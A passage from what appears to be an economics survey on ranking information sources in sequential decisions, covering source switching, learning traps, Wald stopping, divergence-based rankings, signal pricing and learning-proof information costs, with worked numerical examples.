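Now suppose f fails after some history xᵗ. Then g gives her a higher payoff than f in some one-period problem repeated over the remaining periods. If this holds only at a belief other than the one she has at xᵗ, multiplying each state's payoffs by a suitable positive number makes it hold at her own belief. If she faces this problem from the start, she can follow f and switch to g only after xᵗ. The right is then worth at least the probability of xᵗ times the gain from switching there.

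The result covers only discounted problems. If there is a fee for waiting, the right to start with g can be valuable even if f passes, as in the example of the two laboratories that report the same tests in opposite orders.

The on-path ranking shows whether the right to change sources has any value, but not how much. In the earlier example, she wants to leave f 99 times out of 100, but g's probability of being right is only 0.005 higher than a guess's. In the matching problem, the right to leave therefore adds only 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.005, to her expected payoff in period 2.

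### Which source should come first?

Even if f fails at some history, she may do better to wait before leaving it. Suppose f reveals the state in period 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never, while g sends one signal of accuracy 0.75 in period 2. The periods have equal weight, and she faces the matching problem in both. Using f throughout earns 0.6 on average and using g throughout earns 0.625, so f fails at the start. But if she starts with f and moves to g only if f has revealed nothing, she earns

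(1/2)(0.6) + (1/2)(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.7.

So f is the right source to start with, although she would reject it if she had to keep it.

The opposite can happen too. In the example with the late answer and the early hint, f reveals the state in period 2 and g sends a signal of accuracy 7/12 in period 1. With equal weights, f is better at the start in every discounted problem. It is also better after period 1, when g has nothing left to send. The right to leave f is therefore worth nothing, whatever the decision. Here are the average payoffs in the matching problem:

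| Sources used | Period 1 | Period 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| g in both periods | 7/12 | 7/12 | 14/24 |
| f in both periods | 1/2 | 1 | 18/24 |
| g, then f | 7/12 | 1 | 19/24 |

The best plan starts with g. Renou and Venel let her leave f but not g, so their ranking doesn't cover this plan. When she can switch in either direction, a source can satisfy the on-path ranking and still be the wrong one to start with.

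With two periods and a free choice in each, starting with f is worth

δ₁E[V(x₁)] + δ₂E[max{v(x₁, x₂), v(x₁, y₂)}],

where v(…) is again the best expected payoff in period 2 for someone who has seen the signals in brackets, and she chooses the second source after seeing x₁. Starting with g is worth the same expression with y₁ in place of x₁. In the 7/12 example, the second term is the same either way, because she can always use f in period 2. Only the first period matters, and g is better there.

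### A free choice in every period

If a decision maker can choose a source every period, the number of possible plans grows quickly. But suppose two experiments, X and Y, are available in every period, all draws are independent given the state, and one draw of X Blackwell-dominates one draw of Y. If her payoff doesn't depend on which experiment she uses, she never needs Y, whatever the history or the sequential problem.

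The reason is that she can replace any plan that uses Y with one that earns the same without it. Wherever the plan uses Y, she can draw from X instead, use the garbling to turn the result into a fictitious signal from Y, and continue as if that signal were real. In each state, the fictitious signal has the same probabilities as a real one and, like a real one, is independent of all her other signals, past and future. So all her later choices, of experiments as well as actions, have the same probabilities as before. She may do better still by using X's signals directly.

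The argument doesn't depend on how she reached the current history, so it also covers someone who has used Y by mistake until now.

Blackwell's 1951 result on k observations covers choosing the experiments for a fixed sample. The simulation argument extends it to problems where the decision maker acts along the way and her payoff links the periods. If the menu includes other experiments, she can still drop Y, and if X dominates all the others, she can drop them too.

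If neither experiment dominates, the better choice can depend on her current belief. Suppose alarm A sounds with probability 2/5 in state 1 and never in state 0, while alarm B sounds with probability 2/5 in state 0 and never in state 1. She can check one of them before a single matching decision. If her belief in state 1 is 0.6, checking A raises her expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.64, and checking B raises it to 0.76. At a belief of 0.4, checking A gives 0.76 and checking B gives 0.64. She should check the alarm that could prove her current guess wrong, so a signal that moves her belief past 1/2 also changes which alarm she should check next. DeGroot (1962) studied such choices in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, for someone who wants to minimize expected uncertainty after a fixed number of experiments.

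#### Experiments that run out

The simulation argument works only if she can take a fresh draw of X whenever the plan requires one. If she can use each experiment only once, she may do better to start with the worse one.

This example returns to the left-right problem in which R has an expected payoff of q and L has an expected payoff of 1 − q/10, where q is the probability of right, initially 4/5. Test X has accuracy 3/4 and test Y has accuracy 2/3. Waiting has no fee this time, and she decides after exactly two tests. A third test, Z, is about an unrelated matter, and its result is worth 0.02 to her whatever else she knows.

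| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Z first, then X | 0.9500 |
| X first, then Y if X points right and Z if it points left | 0.9503 |
| Y first, then X if Y points right and Z if it points left | 0.9513 |
| X first, then X again if it points right and Z if it points left | 0.9595 |

The last plan, which starts with X, is best if she can repeat tests. Otherwise the third plan, which starts with Y, is best. After a first test that points left, no second test of the main question would change her choice, so she is free to use Z. Starting with Y gives her more chances to use Z because Y points left more often than X.

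The simulation fails because it uses up X, as it did when the worse signal came first and waiting lowered the payoff. Here, taking a second look at the main question means forgoing test Z.

### Normally distributed signals

Choosing among correlated sources isn't easy, even when every source can be used without limit. The coin and the report on whether it matches the state are each worthless alone, so someone who looks only one signal ahead has no reason to use either. Economists call a rule *myopic* if it always picks the source that helps most right now. In *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2017) study when such a rule is optimal.

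In their model, she wants to know ω, a weighted sum of several unknown quantities. Each source reports a different weighted sum of these quantities, plus noise. The unknown quantities and the noise are normally distributed. In each period she takes a fixed number of observations and divides them among the sources as she likes. Her payoff can depend in any way on ω and her whole series of actions, so their results cover every sequential problem.

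With a normal distribution, her remaining uncertainty about ω, measured by its variance, depends only on how often she has used each source, not on what the signals were. A lower variance is also better for every decision. So if she faces one decision at a known date, she should minimise the variance at that date, whatever the decision is.

If one plan minimises the variance at *every* date, it is the best plan in every sequential problem. Greenshtein proved a similar result for fixed sequences of normal signals, and Liang and colleagues extend it to plans in which past signals affect the choice of source.

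Such a plan may not exist. In one of their examples, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are independent with variance 1, and she wants to know θ₁. Source X₁ reports θ₁ − θ₂, X₂ reports θ₂ − θ₃ and X₃ reports θ₃, each with noise of variance 1. If she can make four observations, her best choice is to take three from X₁ and one from X₂. Which source should she use for a fifth?

| Uses of X₁, X₂, X₃ | Total | Remaining variance of θ₁ |
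|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 5 | 0.478 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.483 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 6 | 0.459 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.455 |

Whether the myopic choice is right depends on when the decision-maker will act. If she has to decide after five observations, the fifth should be X₁. If she decides after six, the last two should be X₂ and X₃, because each makes the other more useful. Once she has used X₁ a fourth time, she can no longer reach the best allocation for six.

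Liang and colleagues find three cases in which the myopic rule is optimal for every decision problem. All three assume that the decision maker must use every source to learn ω completely.

- The number of observations per period is large enough.
- The sources are *separable*, which roughly means that using one source doesn't change how the others compare. An example is one biased source together with separate sources about each of its biases, if the biases are independent.
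- Enough time has passed. For almost all sets of sources, the optimal plan is myopic after some finite number of periods.

The first case can require a lot of data. They give a number of observations that is always enough, and it is larger when her initial beliefs about what the sources measure are more precise or more strongly correlated. In the example above, this number is 252 per period.

This happens because correlations matter less as data accumulate. Each use of a source lowers the value of using it again, and may raise or lower the value of using the others. After q uses of every source, the first effect shrinks like 1/q³ and the second shrinks at least as fast as 1/q⁴, so eventually she can treat the sources almost as if they were independent.

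#### Following a schedule or reacting to signals

In *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*, Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2019) let her divide her attention continuously among sources, each about one component of ω. With two components, her best plan is to start by giving all her attention to the component with the higher covariance with ω. From a date she can calculate in advance, she then splits her attention in fixed proportions equal to the components' weights in ω.

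Suppose ω is the sum of two independent components, with variances 6 and 1. She studies only the first component until time 5/6, when its variance has fallen to 1, and then divides her attention equally between the two. At time 2 the variance of ω is about 1.26, compared with 1.46 if she had studied only the first component throughout. If the components have covariance 2 instead of 0, the first stage lasts until time 5/2, because studying the first component also gives her information about the second.

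This plan is best whatever the decision and whenever she stops. With two components, it exists for every decision problem exactly when their covariances with ω add up to at least zero. This always holds if the components have equal weights or are not negatively correlated. With any number of components, the plan requires that the best amount of attention for each source never falls as her total attention rises. Liang and colleagues compare this to a consumer who never buys less of any good when their income rises. If the condition fails, the best plan for a late decision gives some source less attention than an early decision would need, and she can't take back attention she has already given.

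The right to change sources lets her follow a schedule and react to what she sees. In this setting, all of its value comes from the schedule. She could decide today how to divide her attention at every future date, and no signal would give her a reason to change that plan. The same is true of the 7/12 example, where she plans from the start to use g first and then f. In the uneven-delivery example, all the value comes from reacting, because she gains only if she switches after tails and stays after heads.

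### Learning traps

When some sources are not needed to learn ω, the myopic rule can go wrong forever. Liang and Mu (2020), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, study a series of researchers who each choose one observation, publish the result and care only about how accurately they themselves can estimate ω. They can choose from three sources:

- X₁ reports 3ω + b, where b is an unknown bias that stays the same over time and is unrelated to ω.
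- X₂ reports b.
- X₃ reports ω.

Each report has independent noise of variance 1. If b has variance s, X₁ has total noise of variance s + 1 around 3ω. Using X₁ therefore raises the precision of the estimate (1 divided by its variance) by 9/(s + 1). X₃ raises it by 1, and X₂ alone doesn't raise it at all. So if s is above 8, the first researcher chooses X₃. That choice provides no information about b, so every later researcher faces the same comparison and also chooses X₃.

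They would learn faster by alternating between X₁ and X₂. The difference between the two reports is 3ω plus noise of variance 2, so each pair adds 9/2 to the precision, or 9/4 per observation, compared with 1 per observation in the trap.

A single use of X₂ is enough to escape the trap, because it brings the variance of b below 1, however large it was. The next researcher then gains more than 4.5 from X₁, compared with 1 from X₃. But the researcher who uses X₂ learns nothing about ω, so nobody in this model will use it just to help a successor. A single decision maker who cares enough about the future would use X₂ for the sake of later learning.

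Shah and colleagues connect these traps to their result about signals that don't change the current decision. X₂ is such a signal because, on its own, it leaves the best estimate of ω unchanged. Its only effect is to make X₁ more valuable, which a myopic researcher ignores.

Liang and Mu also show when traps can occur. They call a set of sources complementary if using all of them forever would reveal ω, but using only some of them would not. In the example, {X₃} and {X₁, X₂} are both complementary. If every complementary set has as many sources as there are unknown quantities, the researchers eventually learn at the fastest possible rate, whatever they believed at first. If some complementary set has fewer sources, there can be initial beliefs that lead the researchers to use only that set, even if it is not the best one. The example has two unknowns, ω and b, and {X₃} has only one source,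 so a trap is possible.

The size of the set matters because of what the researchers learn about biases while learning ω. If they must learn every bias to learn ω, they will eventually know enough to recognise the best sources. If they can learn ω without learning some bias, they may keep undervaluing the sources that have it.

As a result, making a source worse can speed up learning. If X₃ reported ω + b instead of ω, the researchers could no longer learn ω without learning about b, and they would end up using X₁ and X₂. Removing X₃ would have the same effect. Having a better source available can harm a series of people who each plan only for themselves, though it never harms one person who plans ahead.

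Two other remedies do not change the menu. A funder can pay for research on b, or reward researchers for their results over several periods. If ω never changes, a trapped community still learns it eventually, so its average loss per period approaches zero as it becomes more patient. If ω drifts, the average loss can stay large.

### When actions affect what she sees

In all these models, she chooses what to observe separately from the actions that earn her payoff. A shop can't separate the two, because the price that earns today's profit also determines what it learns about demand.

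This makes it harder to define a ranking of sources, because a ranking has to keep the two sources fixed while the decision problem varies. If the signals depend on her actions, a new set of actions also changes the sources. Renou and Venel solve this by placing *controls* between actions and signals. A control is the part of an action's consequences that affects information, such as which customers hear about a price. The sources specify how signals depend on controls, and the decision problem specifies how controls depend on actions. Renou and Venel assume that she sees the controls and that the link from actions to controls doesn't depend on the state, since otherwise the controls would themselves be signals.

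A free choice between sources fits this framework. Each action then includes the choice of the next period's source, and the control is that source's name.

To imitate g, someone with f still uses f's signals to draw fictitious signals from g and acts on them. But her actions now also set the controls, which determine the signals she gets from f next. The imitation therefore has to produce the right actions and leave her enough information to keep imitating g.

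In the earlier case, one signal arrives in period 1, in period 2 or never. Her first action sets a control k, which affects only the chance that the signal arrives in period 2. By the inequality given earlier, f beats g exactly when, for every k, the expected share of the total weight during which she has the signal is at least as large under f as under g. If the signal arrives in period 1, she has nothing left to learn, so the control no longer matters. If it doesn't, she has seen nothing that could guide her choice of k. Choosing k at random then only averages these shares, so it is enough to check each k separately.

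For example, suppose a firm gives the two periods equal weight and can advertise or not:

| | Signal in period 1 | Signal in period 2 | Expected share of weight with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, with advertising | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| g, with advertising | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| f, without advertising | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| g, without advertising | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

A firm that can advertise for free should choose f and advertise. But f isn't better than g in general, because some firms may be unable to advertise profitably, and they would learn more from g. The condition compares the sources at each control, rather than comparing f at its best control with g at its best control.

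#### Searching for a moving target

Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, study a case where the state changes over time and the decision maker can change what to observe. A target moves at random among k places, and its next position depends only on its current one. Each day a searcher picks one place and learns only whether the target is there. The payoff depends only on the guess on the last day, n, so the earlier picks serve only to gather information. When k is larger than two, checking one place doesn't in general dominate checking another, so the searcher can't rely on one best experiment.

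An extra day of searching can't lower the best payoff if the target's initial position follows the chain's stationary distribution, meaning that the probability of each place stays the same from one day to the next until the searcher learns something. The searcher could ignore the first observation and face the same problem as before. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are k places, Shaiderman and Solan also show that the best payoff on day n is within (1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹ of its limit. With four places, 17 earlier observations are enough to get within 0.01.

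In some cases the searcher reaches the limit after a few days. In one example with four places, where the payoff is the probability of a correct final guess, two earlier observations raise the payoff to about 0.5001, and a third adds nothing. In another example, a target on a circle of four places moves to one of the two neighbouring places each day, with equal probability. After one successful search, the searcher knows which two places the target could be in on each later day, and guesses correctly half the time. But the first success may take any number of days, so the probability of a correct final guess keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it.

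If the target's initial position doesn't follow the stationary distribution, a longer search can make the searcher worse off. Suppose there are two places and the target is certain to start in the first. Each day, it stays with probability 0.9 if it is in the first place and 0.5 if it is in the second. With only two places, every search reveals where the target is. The best probability of a correct final guess is 1 on day 1, then 0.9, 0.86 and 0.844, and it keeps falling towards 5/6. Shaiderman and Solan give another two-place example in which the value falls every day.

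This doesn't contradict the rule that free information never hurts, because that rule applies only when the decision stays the same. An extra observation before day 4 can't hurt a guess about day 4. But postponing the guess from day 3 to day 4 also changes what the searcher has to guess, and the target's position on day 4 may be harder to predict.

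## What changes when the observer decides when to stop?

A pollster can question 1,000 voters and then report, or stop as soon as the answer is clear. Most comparisons so far have fixed the number of signals in advance. In the example where the worse signal should come first, the decision maker had one chance to stop early and save a fee. Here she can stop after any signal.

### Wald's stopping problem

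The statistician Abraham Wald studied the choice of when to stop in the 1940s. The decision maker pays a cost c for each signal from a single experiment, and the signals are independent given the state. After every signal, she either takes a final action or pays for another signal. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, treated the general problem with several possible actions.

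The observer's best rule for when to stop depends only on her current belief. As *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) explains, that belief contains everything she learned from past signals, and she can't recover the money she has spent. If the cost is low enough, she buys another signal when her belief is in an intermediate range and acts when it is extreme.

In the matching problem, the observer receives a payoff of 1 for naming the true state. Suppose the two states are equally likely and each signal has accuracy 3/4. Her belief then depends only on how many more signals favor one state than the other, so reaching a belief threshold means reaching a certain lead in the number of signals.

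| Lead at which she stops | Chance of error | Average number of signals | Payoff if each signal costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1.0 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 3.2 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 5.6 | 0.686 |

At this cost she should stop at a lead of two, when she is 90 per cent sure. A fixed sample of five signals has an error rate of 0.104, so stopping at a lead of two gives slightly fewer errors with about a third fewer signals. The fixed sample wastes signals when the first three agree, because the last two can't change her answer. When the five signals split three to two, she has to act while only 75 per cent sure.

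She will also want to keep to this rule. If her first hundred signals split evenly, her belief is back at 1/2 and she faces the same choice as at the start, so she buys another signal.

### Crowd labels and expert labels

Letting the observer decide when to stop can reverse the ranking of two experiments. Li and Liu give an example in which a decision maker faces the matching problem and can buy labels from either a crowd pool or an expert pool. A crowd label names the true state with probability 0.75. An expert label is blank with probability 0.9, and otherwise names the true state with probability 0.999. In one version she buys exactly twenty labels, and in the other she can stop whenever she likes, as long as she buys no more than twenty on average.

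| | Error with the crowd pool | Error with the expert pool |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty labels, fixed in advance | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Twenty labels on average, free stopping | 0.0017% | 0.0005% |

With twenty labels fixed, there is a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, that every label from the expert pool is blank and she has to guess. Better experts wouldn't help much, since almost all her errors come from these guesses. If she can stop when she likes, she can avoid them by collecting labels until an expert one arrives. She offsets the extra labels by stopping early when an expert label arrives sooner.

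With the crowd pool, she can wait for a lead of ten using twenty labels on average, which gives odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. With the expert pool, she can almost always wait for a lead of two expert labels, which gives odds of about a million to 1. Reaching that lead takes 20.04 labels on average, slightly over the budget, so about once in 250 cases she has to settle for a single expert label. These cases cause most of the remaining errors.

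The budget limits the average number of labels, calculated at the start. If her first ten crowd labels split evenly, she expects to buy another twenty, for a total of thirty. Someone who applied the limit of twenty again at every history would have to stop with weaker evidence. Li and Liu justify the average by considering many separate problems that share a fixed total of labels, so that labels saved on some problems can be used for long searches in others. Under a hard cap of twenty labels per problem, stopping early would gain her nothing, and the crowd pool would again be the better source.

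#### Average evidence per signal

The logarithm of the odds is a convenient measure of evidence, because the contributions of independent signals add up. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of an experiment f, for a state θ against another state θ′, is the average evidence that one signal gives for θ when θ is true:

I(θ, θ′) = Σ f(x | θ) log [ f(x | θ) / f(x | θ′) ],

with the sum running over the signals x. It is the Rényi divergence at t = 1, from the family that ranks experiments in large fixed samples.

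With natural logarithms, a crowd label has a divergence of (0.75 − 0.25) log 3 = 0.549 in either state, and a label from the expert pool has a divergence of 0.1 × (0.999 − 0.001) × log 999 = 0.689. By Wald's identity, the average evidence she has when she stops is the divergence times the average number of signals. The expert pool therefore gives her more evidence for the same budget, although most of its labels are blank.

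If one label in ten comes from an expert, the experts have to be right about 99.6 per cent of the time for the pool's divergence to exceed the crowd's. When they are right 99 per cent of the time, the pool's divergence is only 0.450, which is below the crowd's.

The size of the budget matters too. The following table shows the lowest possible error in the matching problem with free stopping.

| Average number of labels | Crowd pool | Expert pool |
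|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| 15 | 0.030% | 0.050% |
| 20 | 0.0017% | 0.0005% |
| 25 | 0.00013% | 0.00005% |

The expert pool is ahead at ten labels, behind at fifteen and ahead again at twenty. Its evidence comes in steps of about ten labels, so a budget of fifteen covers one step and half of the next. We can expect a general ranking only once the budget is large enough that this unevenness doesn't matter.

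### Li and Liu's theorem

Li and Liu define two such rankings. Experiment f *large-budget dominates* g if there is some budget above which f is at least as valuable in every decision problem. It *small-cost dominates* g if, in each decision problem, f is at least as valuable net of signal costs whenever the cost per signal is low enough. This cost threshold can vary with the problem, because doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as halving the cost.

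Their theorem says that the two rankings coincide, and that f dominates g exactly when

I(θ, θ′) is larger under f than under g for every ordered pair of different states.

The theorem assumes that no signal rules out a state and that the two experiments never have equal divergences for the same ordered pair of states. There are two inequalities to check with two states and six with three.

Both directions count because an experiment may be good at confirming one state and poor at confirming the other. Take an alarm that sounds with probability 0.4 in state 1 and 0.01 in state 0. It has a divergence of 1.175 when state 1 is true but only 0.459 when state 0 is true, so neither the alarm nor a crowd label dominates the other. For small c, an approximation by the statistician Herman Chernoff shows how much she loses compared with knowing the state:

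c log(1/c) × [ p(1)/I(1, 0) + p(0)/I(0, 1) ].

Each fraction is the probability of a state divided by the speed at which she gathers evidence when that state is true. By this formula, the crowd labels are better if her prior probability of state 0 is above about 0.73, and the alarm is better if it is below that. The formula also shows why larger divergences are necessary in general. If f confirms some state more slowly than g does, then g does better in a problem where that state is very likely.

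For two states, dominance in large fixed samples requires higher Rényi divergences at every t, while dominance under free stopping requires them only at t = 1, so free stopping makes more pairs of sources comparable. Li and Liu also show that if fewer than about 13 per cent of a pool's labels are informative, the crowd pool beats it in large fixed samples, however accurate those labels are. Under free stopping, a pool with any share of informative labels can beat the crowd pool if those labels are accurate enough.

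#### Reproducing one experiment with another

Chernoff's formula applies to one decision problem at a time, but large-budget dominance requires a single budget that works for all of them. Li and Liu obtain such a budget by extending the idea of a garbling. They prove that any report someone can produce by sampling g and stopping when she likes can also be produced by sampling f, with exactly the same probabilities in every state.

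To do this, the owner of f randomly draws a guess about the state and a report that g might have led to. She samples f to test the guess. If the evidence for the guessed state, against every alternative, exceeds the evidence in the report by a set margin, she releases the report. If the evidence against the guess reaches the margin first, she discards both and starts again with fresh signals. Li and Liu show that she can choose the probabilities of her guesses so that an attempt is equally likely to succeed in every state. A failed attempt then gives no information about the state, and the reports she releases have the right distribution.

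If the original procedure uses T signals from g on average when the state is θ, the reproduction uses at most

ρT + A√T

signals from f. Here ρ is the largest ratio of g's divergence to f's, comparing θ with each other state, and A depends on the two experiments but not on the procedure. For the two pools ρ is about 0.80. A procedure that uses 1,000 crowd labels therefore takes about 800 labels from the expert pool, plus an overhead of at most A√1000, or about 32A. Since the overhead grows more slowly than the saving, the expert pool needs no more labels than the crowd pool once the budget exceeds about 24A².

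The reproduction matches only the final report, and it produces that report after a different number of signals. This is enough only for someone who takes a single action at the end. An adapted garbling, by contrast, provides a fictitious signal in each period, so its user can act along the way.

Ties between divergences are an exception. Li and Liu construct two three-state experiments, f and g, in which f's divergences are never lower than g's but some are equal. Reproducing certain procedures that use n signals from g takes at least n + κ√n signals from f, for some positive κ, so f does not large-budget dominate g. They leave open how to rank experiments with ties, and what happens under hard caps or when each further signal costs more than the last.

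#### Changing pools after the first expert label

The theorem compares using f throughout with using g throughout. Someone who may change pools can still want to leave the one that is better in advance. Suppose she faces the matching problem and each label costs 0.00001. Compared with knowing the state for free, she loses about 0.000201 if she uses only the expert pool and about 0.000217 if she uses only the crowd pool, so the expert pool is better in advance.

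After one expert label, the observer is 99.9 per cent sure. Waiting for a second would take about ten more labels and leave her surer than she needs to be. She loses less by buying crowd labels until those that agree with the expert outnumber those that disagree by four, which usually takes about eight labels, or until they have clearly refuted the expert. Her total loss under this plan is only about 0.000193. The expert pool provides evidence faster on average, but crowd labels let her stop closer to the level of certainty she wants.

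### Paying for signals

The cost per signal is often a price that somebody sets. Lehrer and Wang (2023), in *The Value of Information in Stopping Problems*, ask how a seller should charge a buyer who decides after each signal whether to act or continue. The seller may use any schedule of fees, including fees that depend on the signals. They prove that a single upfront fee brings in as much as any other schedule. The highest upfront fee the buyer will pay is her best expected payoff with free signals minus her payoff from acting at once.

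Suppose a seller has three signals of accuracy 3/4 and the buyer faces the matching problem without discounting. Three free signals raise the buyer's payoff from 0.5 to about 0.844, so the seller can charge about 0.344 upfront. With a fixed price per signal, the seller earns at most 0.25, by selling one signal. The buyer continues after the first signal only if the price is about 0.068 or less. She then buys about 2.4 signals on average, and the seller earns at most about 0.16.

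A fee per signal makes the buyer stop too early, at histories where another signal would have been worth having. Once she has paid an upfront fee, she uses the signals as if they were free, so the seller can collect the whole benefit through that fee. A seller who is more patient than the buyer should instead agree on a fixed sum to be paid later, since the buyer will promise a much larger sum if she can postpone the payment.

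#### A better experiment need not mean longer sampling

Lehrer and Wang also compare two experiments when one Blackwell-dominates the other. At every date and belief, the better experiment gives the buyer at least as high a payoff, and she waits at every belief where she would wait with the worse one. This does not necessarily mean that she samples for longer.

She may not, because better signals also move her belief faster. In the matching problem, when each signal costs 0.05, the best rules are as follows.

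| Accuracy of each signal | Average number of signals | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 3.2 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 |

Signals of accuracy 0.52 are not worth their price. With signals of accuracy 0.95, the observer would buy another even at a belief of 0.9, where she would stop if the accuracy were 0.75. But her belief is never 0.9, because her first signal moves it straight to 0.95.

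In one of Lehrer and Wang's examples, an investor receives signals with normally distributed noise and waits until she is confident enough to invest. If conditions are good and her initial belief is just below the level at which she would invest, less noisy signals lengthen her wait because they raise that level. If she starts out very pessimistic, less noisy signals shorten her wait. A more patient investor never stops sooner on average.

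### When the state changes while she waits

If the state changes, old signals lose their value, and the observer may do better to save a signal for later. In another of Lehrer and Wang's examples, an investment gains 10 in good conditions and loses 10 in bad ones. Conditions are good at the start with probability 0.1, and they stay the same from one period to the next with probability 0.6. The investor can use one signal of accuracy 0.55. If she uses it in the first period after the start, the probability she assigns to good conditions is at most 0.494 one period later, so she never invests. If she waits until the second period, a favourable signal raises that probability to 0.534 and she invests.

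Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, rank experiments for a decision maker who chooses when to stop. In every period she runs the same experiment for free, then either takes one irreversible action or waits, but she must act by a deadline. There is no discounting, and her payoff depends on the state at the time she acts.

When the deadline is far enough away, the comparison depends on which beliefs each experiment can produce, however rarely it produces them. Kim and Obara prove that f is at least as good as g in all these problems, for every sufficiently late deadline, exactly when each posterior under g is an average of posteriors under f. With two states, this means that f can produce beliefs at least as extreme as g's in both directions. Blackwell dominance also restricts how likely these beliefs are, which doesn't matter here because the observer can wait for a rare signal.

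Suppose only one label in a hundred from an expert pool is informative, again with accuracy 0.999. If the state is fixed, the pool's divergence is 0.069, far below the crowd's 0.549, so the crowd is preferred under Li and Liu's theorem. Suppose instead that the state is drawn afresh each day with equal odds, and she sees one label a day. Yesterday's label gives her no information about today's state, so crowd labels never make her more than 75 per cent sure. With the expert pool, she can wait for an expert label and act that day. This makes her more likely to be right by the deadline than she would be with the crowd if she has at least 70 days, and her chance of being right is about 0.97 if she has 300.

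This preference for the expert pool doesn't hold at every history. If no expert label has arrived by the last day, she would want to switch to the crowd, because a crowd label would make her right with probability 0.75, compared with 0.505 for one more label from the expert pool.

The theorem requires that every signal be possible in every state. It excludes pairs of sources whose most extreme beliefs coincide, and initial beliefs more extreme than any the observer could hold later. Such an initial belief may be useful only at the beginning, before a rare signal has had time to arrive. If the state never changes and signals are free, the observer has no reason to act before the deadline. The comparison is then between fixed samples again, so the order for large fixed samples applies instead.

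### Which costs survive replanning?

Economists often assign a cost directly to each experiment without modeling the sequence of signals, as if the decision maker bought the experiment in one step. That cost may be too high if she could get the same information more cheaply in several steps.

Suppose exactly one of three parts of a machine is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the one. For a cost of 1, a mechanic can test whether a given part is faulty. Testing two parts at once always identifies the faulty one and costs 2. But the mechanic can test part A first, and test part B only if A is sound. This gives the same information for

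1 + (2/3)(1) = 5/3

on average. A cost of 2 for finding the faulty part therefore doesn't survive replanning, while a cost of 5/3 does, because no other order of tests is cheaper.

Bloedel and Zhong, in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, call a cost *sequential learning-proof* if it has this property. They start from a direct cost, which assigns a cost to each possible step, and let the decision maker find the least costly way to reach a given experiment. The resulting minimum is an indirect cost, and the sequential learning-proof costs are exactly those that can arise this way. An earlier version of the paper, Bloedel and Zhong (2020), shows that a cost is sequential learning-proof if more informative experiments cost at least as much as less informative ones and no two-step plan costs less than running the experiment in one step.

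The expected total cost usually depends on the prior, even if the cost of each step doesn't. If part A is faulty with probability 0.8, the observer can test it first and will need a second test with probability 0.2, so finding the faulty part costs only 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 on average. Some economists object to costs that depend on beliefs, since a laboratory test uses the same materials whatever anyone expects. Bloedel and Zhong answer that this objection assumes a single step, whereas someone who can plan several steps will order them by what she expects to find.

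#### Costs that are the same for every plan

For some costs, all ways of splitting an experiment are equally expensive. Economists call them *uniformly posterior separable*. There is a convex function C of beliefs, and moving from a belief p to random posteriors q costs

E[C(q)] − C(p).

If she pauses at an intermediate belief, one step adds C at that belief and the next subtracts it, so the total stays the same. Bloedel and Zhong show that, under mild smoothness conditions, every learning-proof cost has this form.

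Wald's problem leads to a cost of this kind. In *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, Morris and Strack (2019) study it with two states. They find that by choosing when to stop, the observer can reach any distribution of posteriors that averages to her prior. The expected cost is the expected change in the log-likelihood ratio, which measures the evidence for the true state. At belief p, this evidence averages (2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p)).

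In units where a signal of accuracy 3/4 costs 1 at a belief of 1/2, C(1/2) = 0, C(3/4) = 1 and C(9/10) = 3.2, with C(1 − p) = C(p). From a belief of 1/2, a signal of accuracy 9/10 costs 3.2 in one step. If she first buys the signal of accuracy 3/4, she pays 1, and moving from there to a belief of 9/10 or 1/10 costs another 3.2 − 1 = 2.2. The total is again 3.2, which is also the average number of signals of accuracy 3/4 she needed for a lead of two.

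Morris and Strack find that with three or more states, she can't reach every distribution by sampling this way, although the cost formula extends to those she can reach. Li and Liu find a further difference when someone produces many copies of one experiment by sampling another. Suppose a product is either sound or has one of two defects, and each measurement of a sound product gives evidence against both defects. One laboratory test checks for the first defect and another for the second. In Li and Liu's example, when the product is sound, producing each test separately takes one measurement per copy, but producing both together also takes only one, so two tests can cost less together than separately. These costs belong to a wider class that Bordoli and Iijima (2025) derive from general principles in *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence*.

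If every way of splitting learning over time costs the same, the cost of information gives the observer no reason to spread her learning out. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla 2025) uses this to isolate the effect of a changing state. Its decision maker acts continuously and incurs a fixed cost, plus a uniformly posterior separable cost, each time she gathers information. If the state never changed, she would gather information at most once. With two states that keep changing, she eventually either stops learning or updates at regular intervals, and which she does can depend on her initial information. If she begins with little, she may never find more worth the cost, even in a problem where she would have kept updating forever had she begun better informed.

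## What if later preferences differ from earlier ones?

Suppose now that the decision maker's tastes change over time, while she still updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The standard case is *present bias*, in which a person gives extra weight to whatever period she is in. Economists usually give the current period a weight of 1 and a period s steps ahead a weight of βδˢ, where β is below 1. They treat the person at each date as a separate *self*.

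With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, she starts with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on three periods, so periods 2 and 3 matter equally to her. When period 2 arrives, her weights on periods 2 and 3 become 2/3 and 1/3, so period 2 now matters twice as much to her as period 3.

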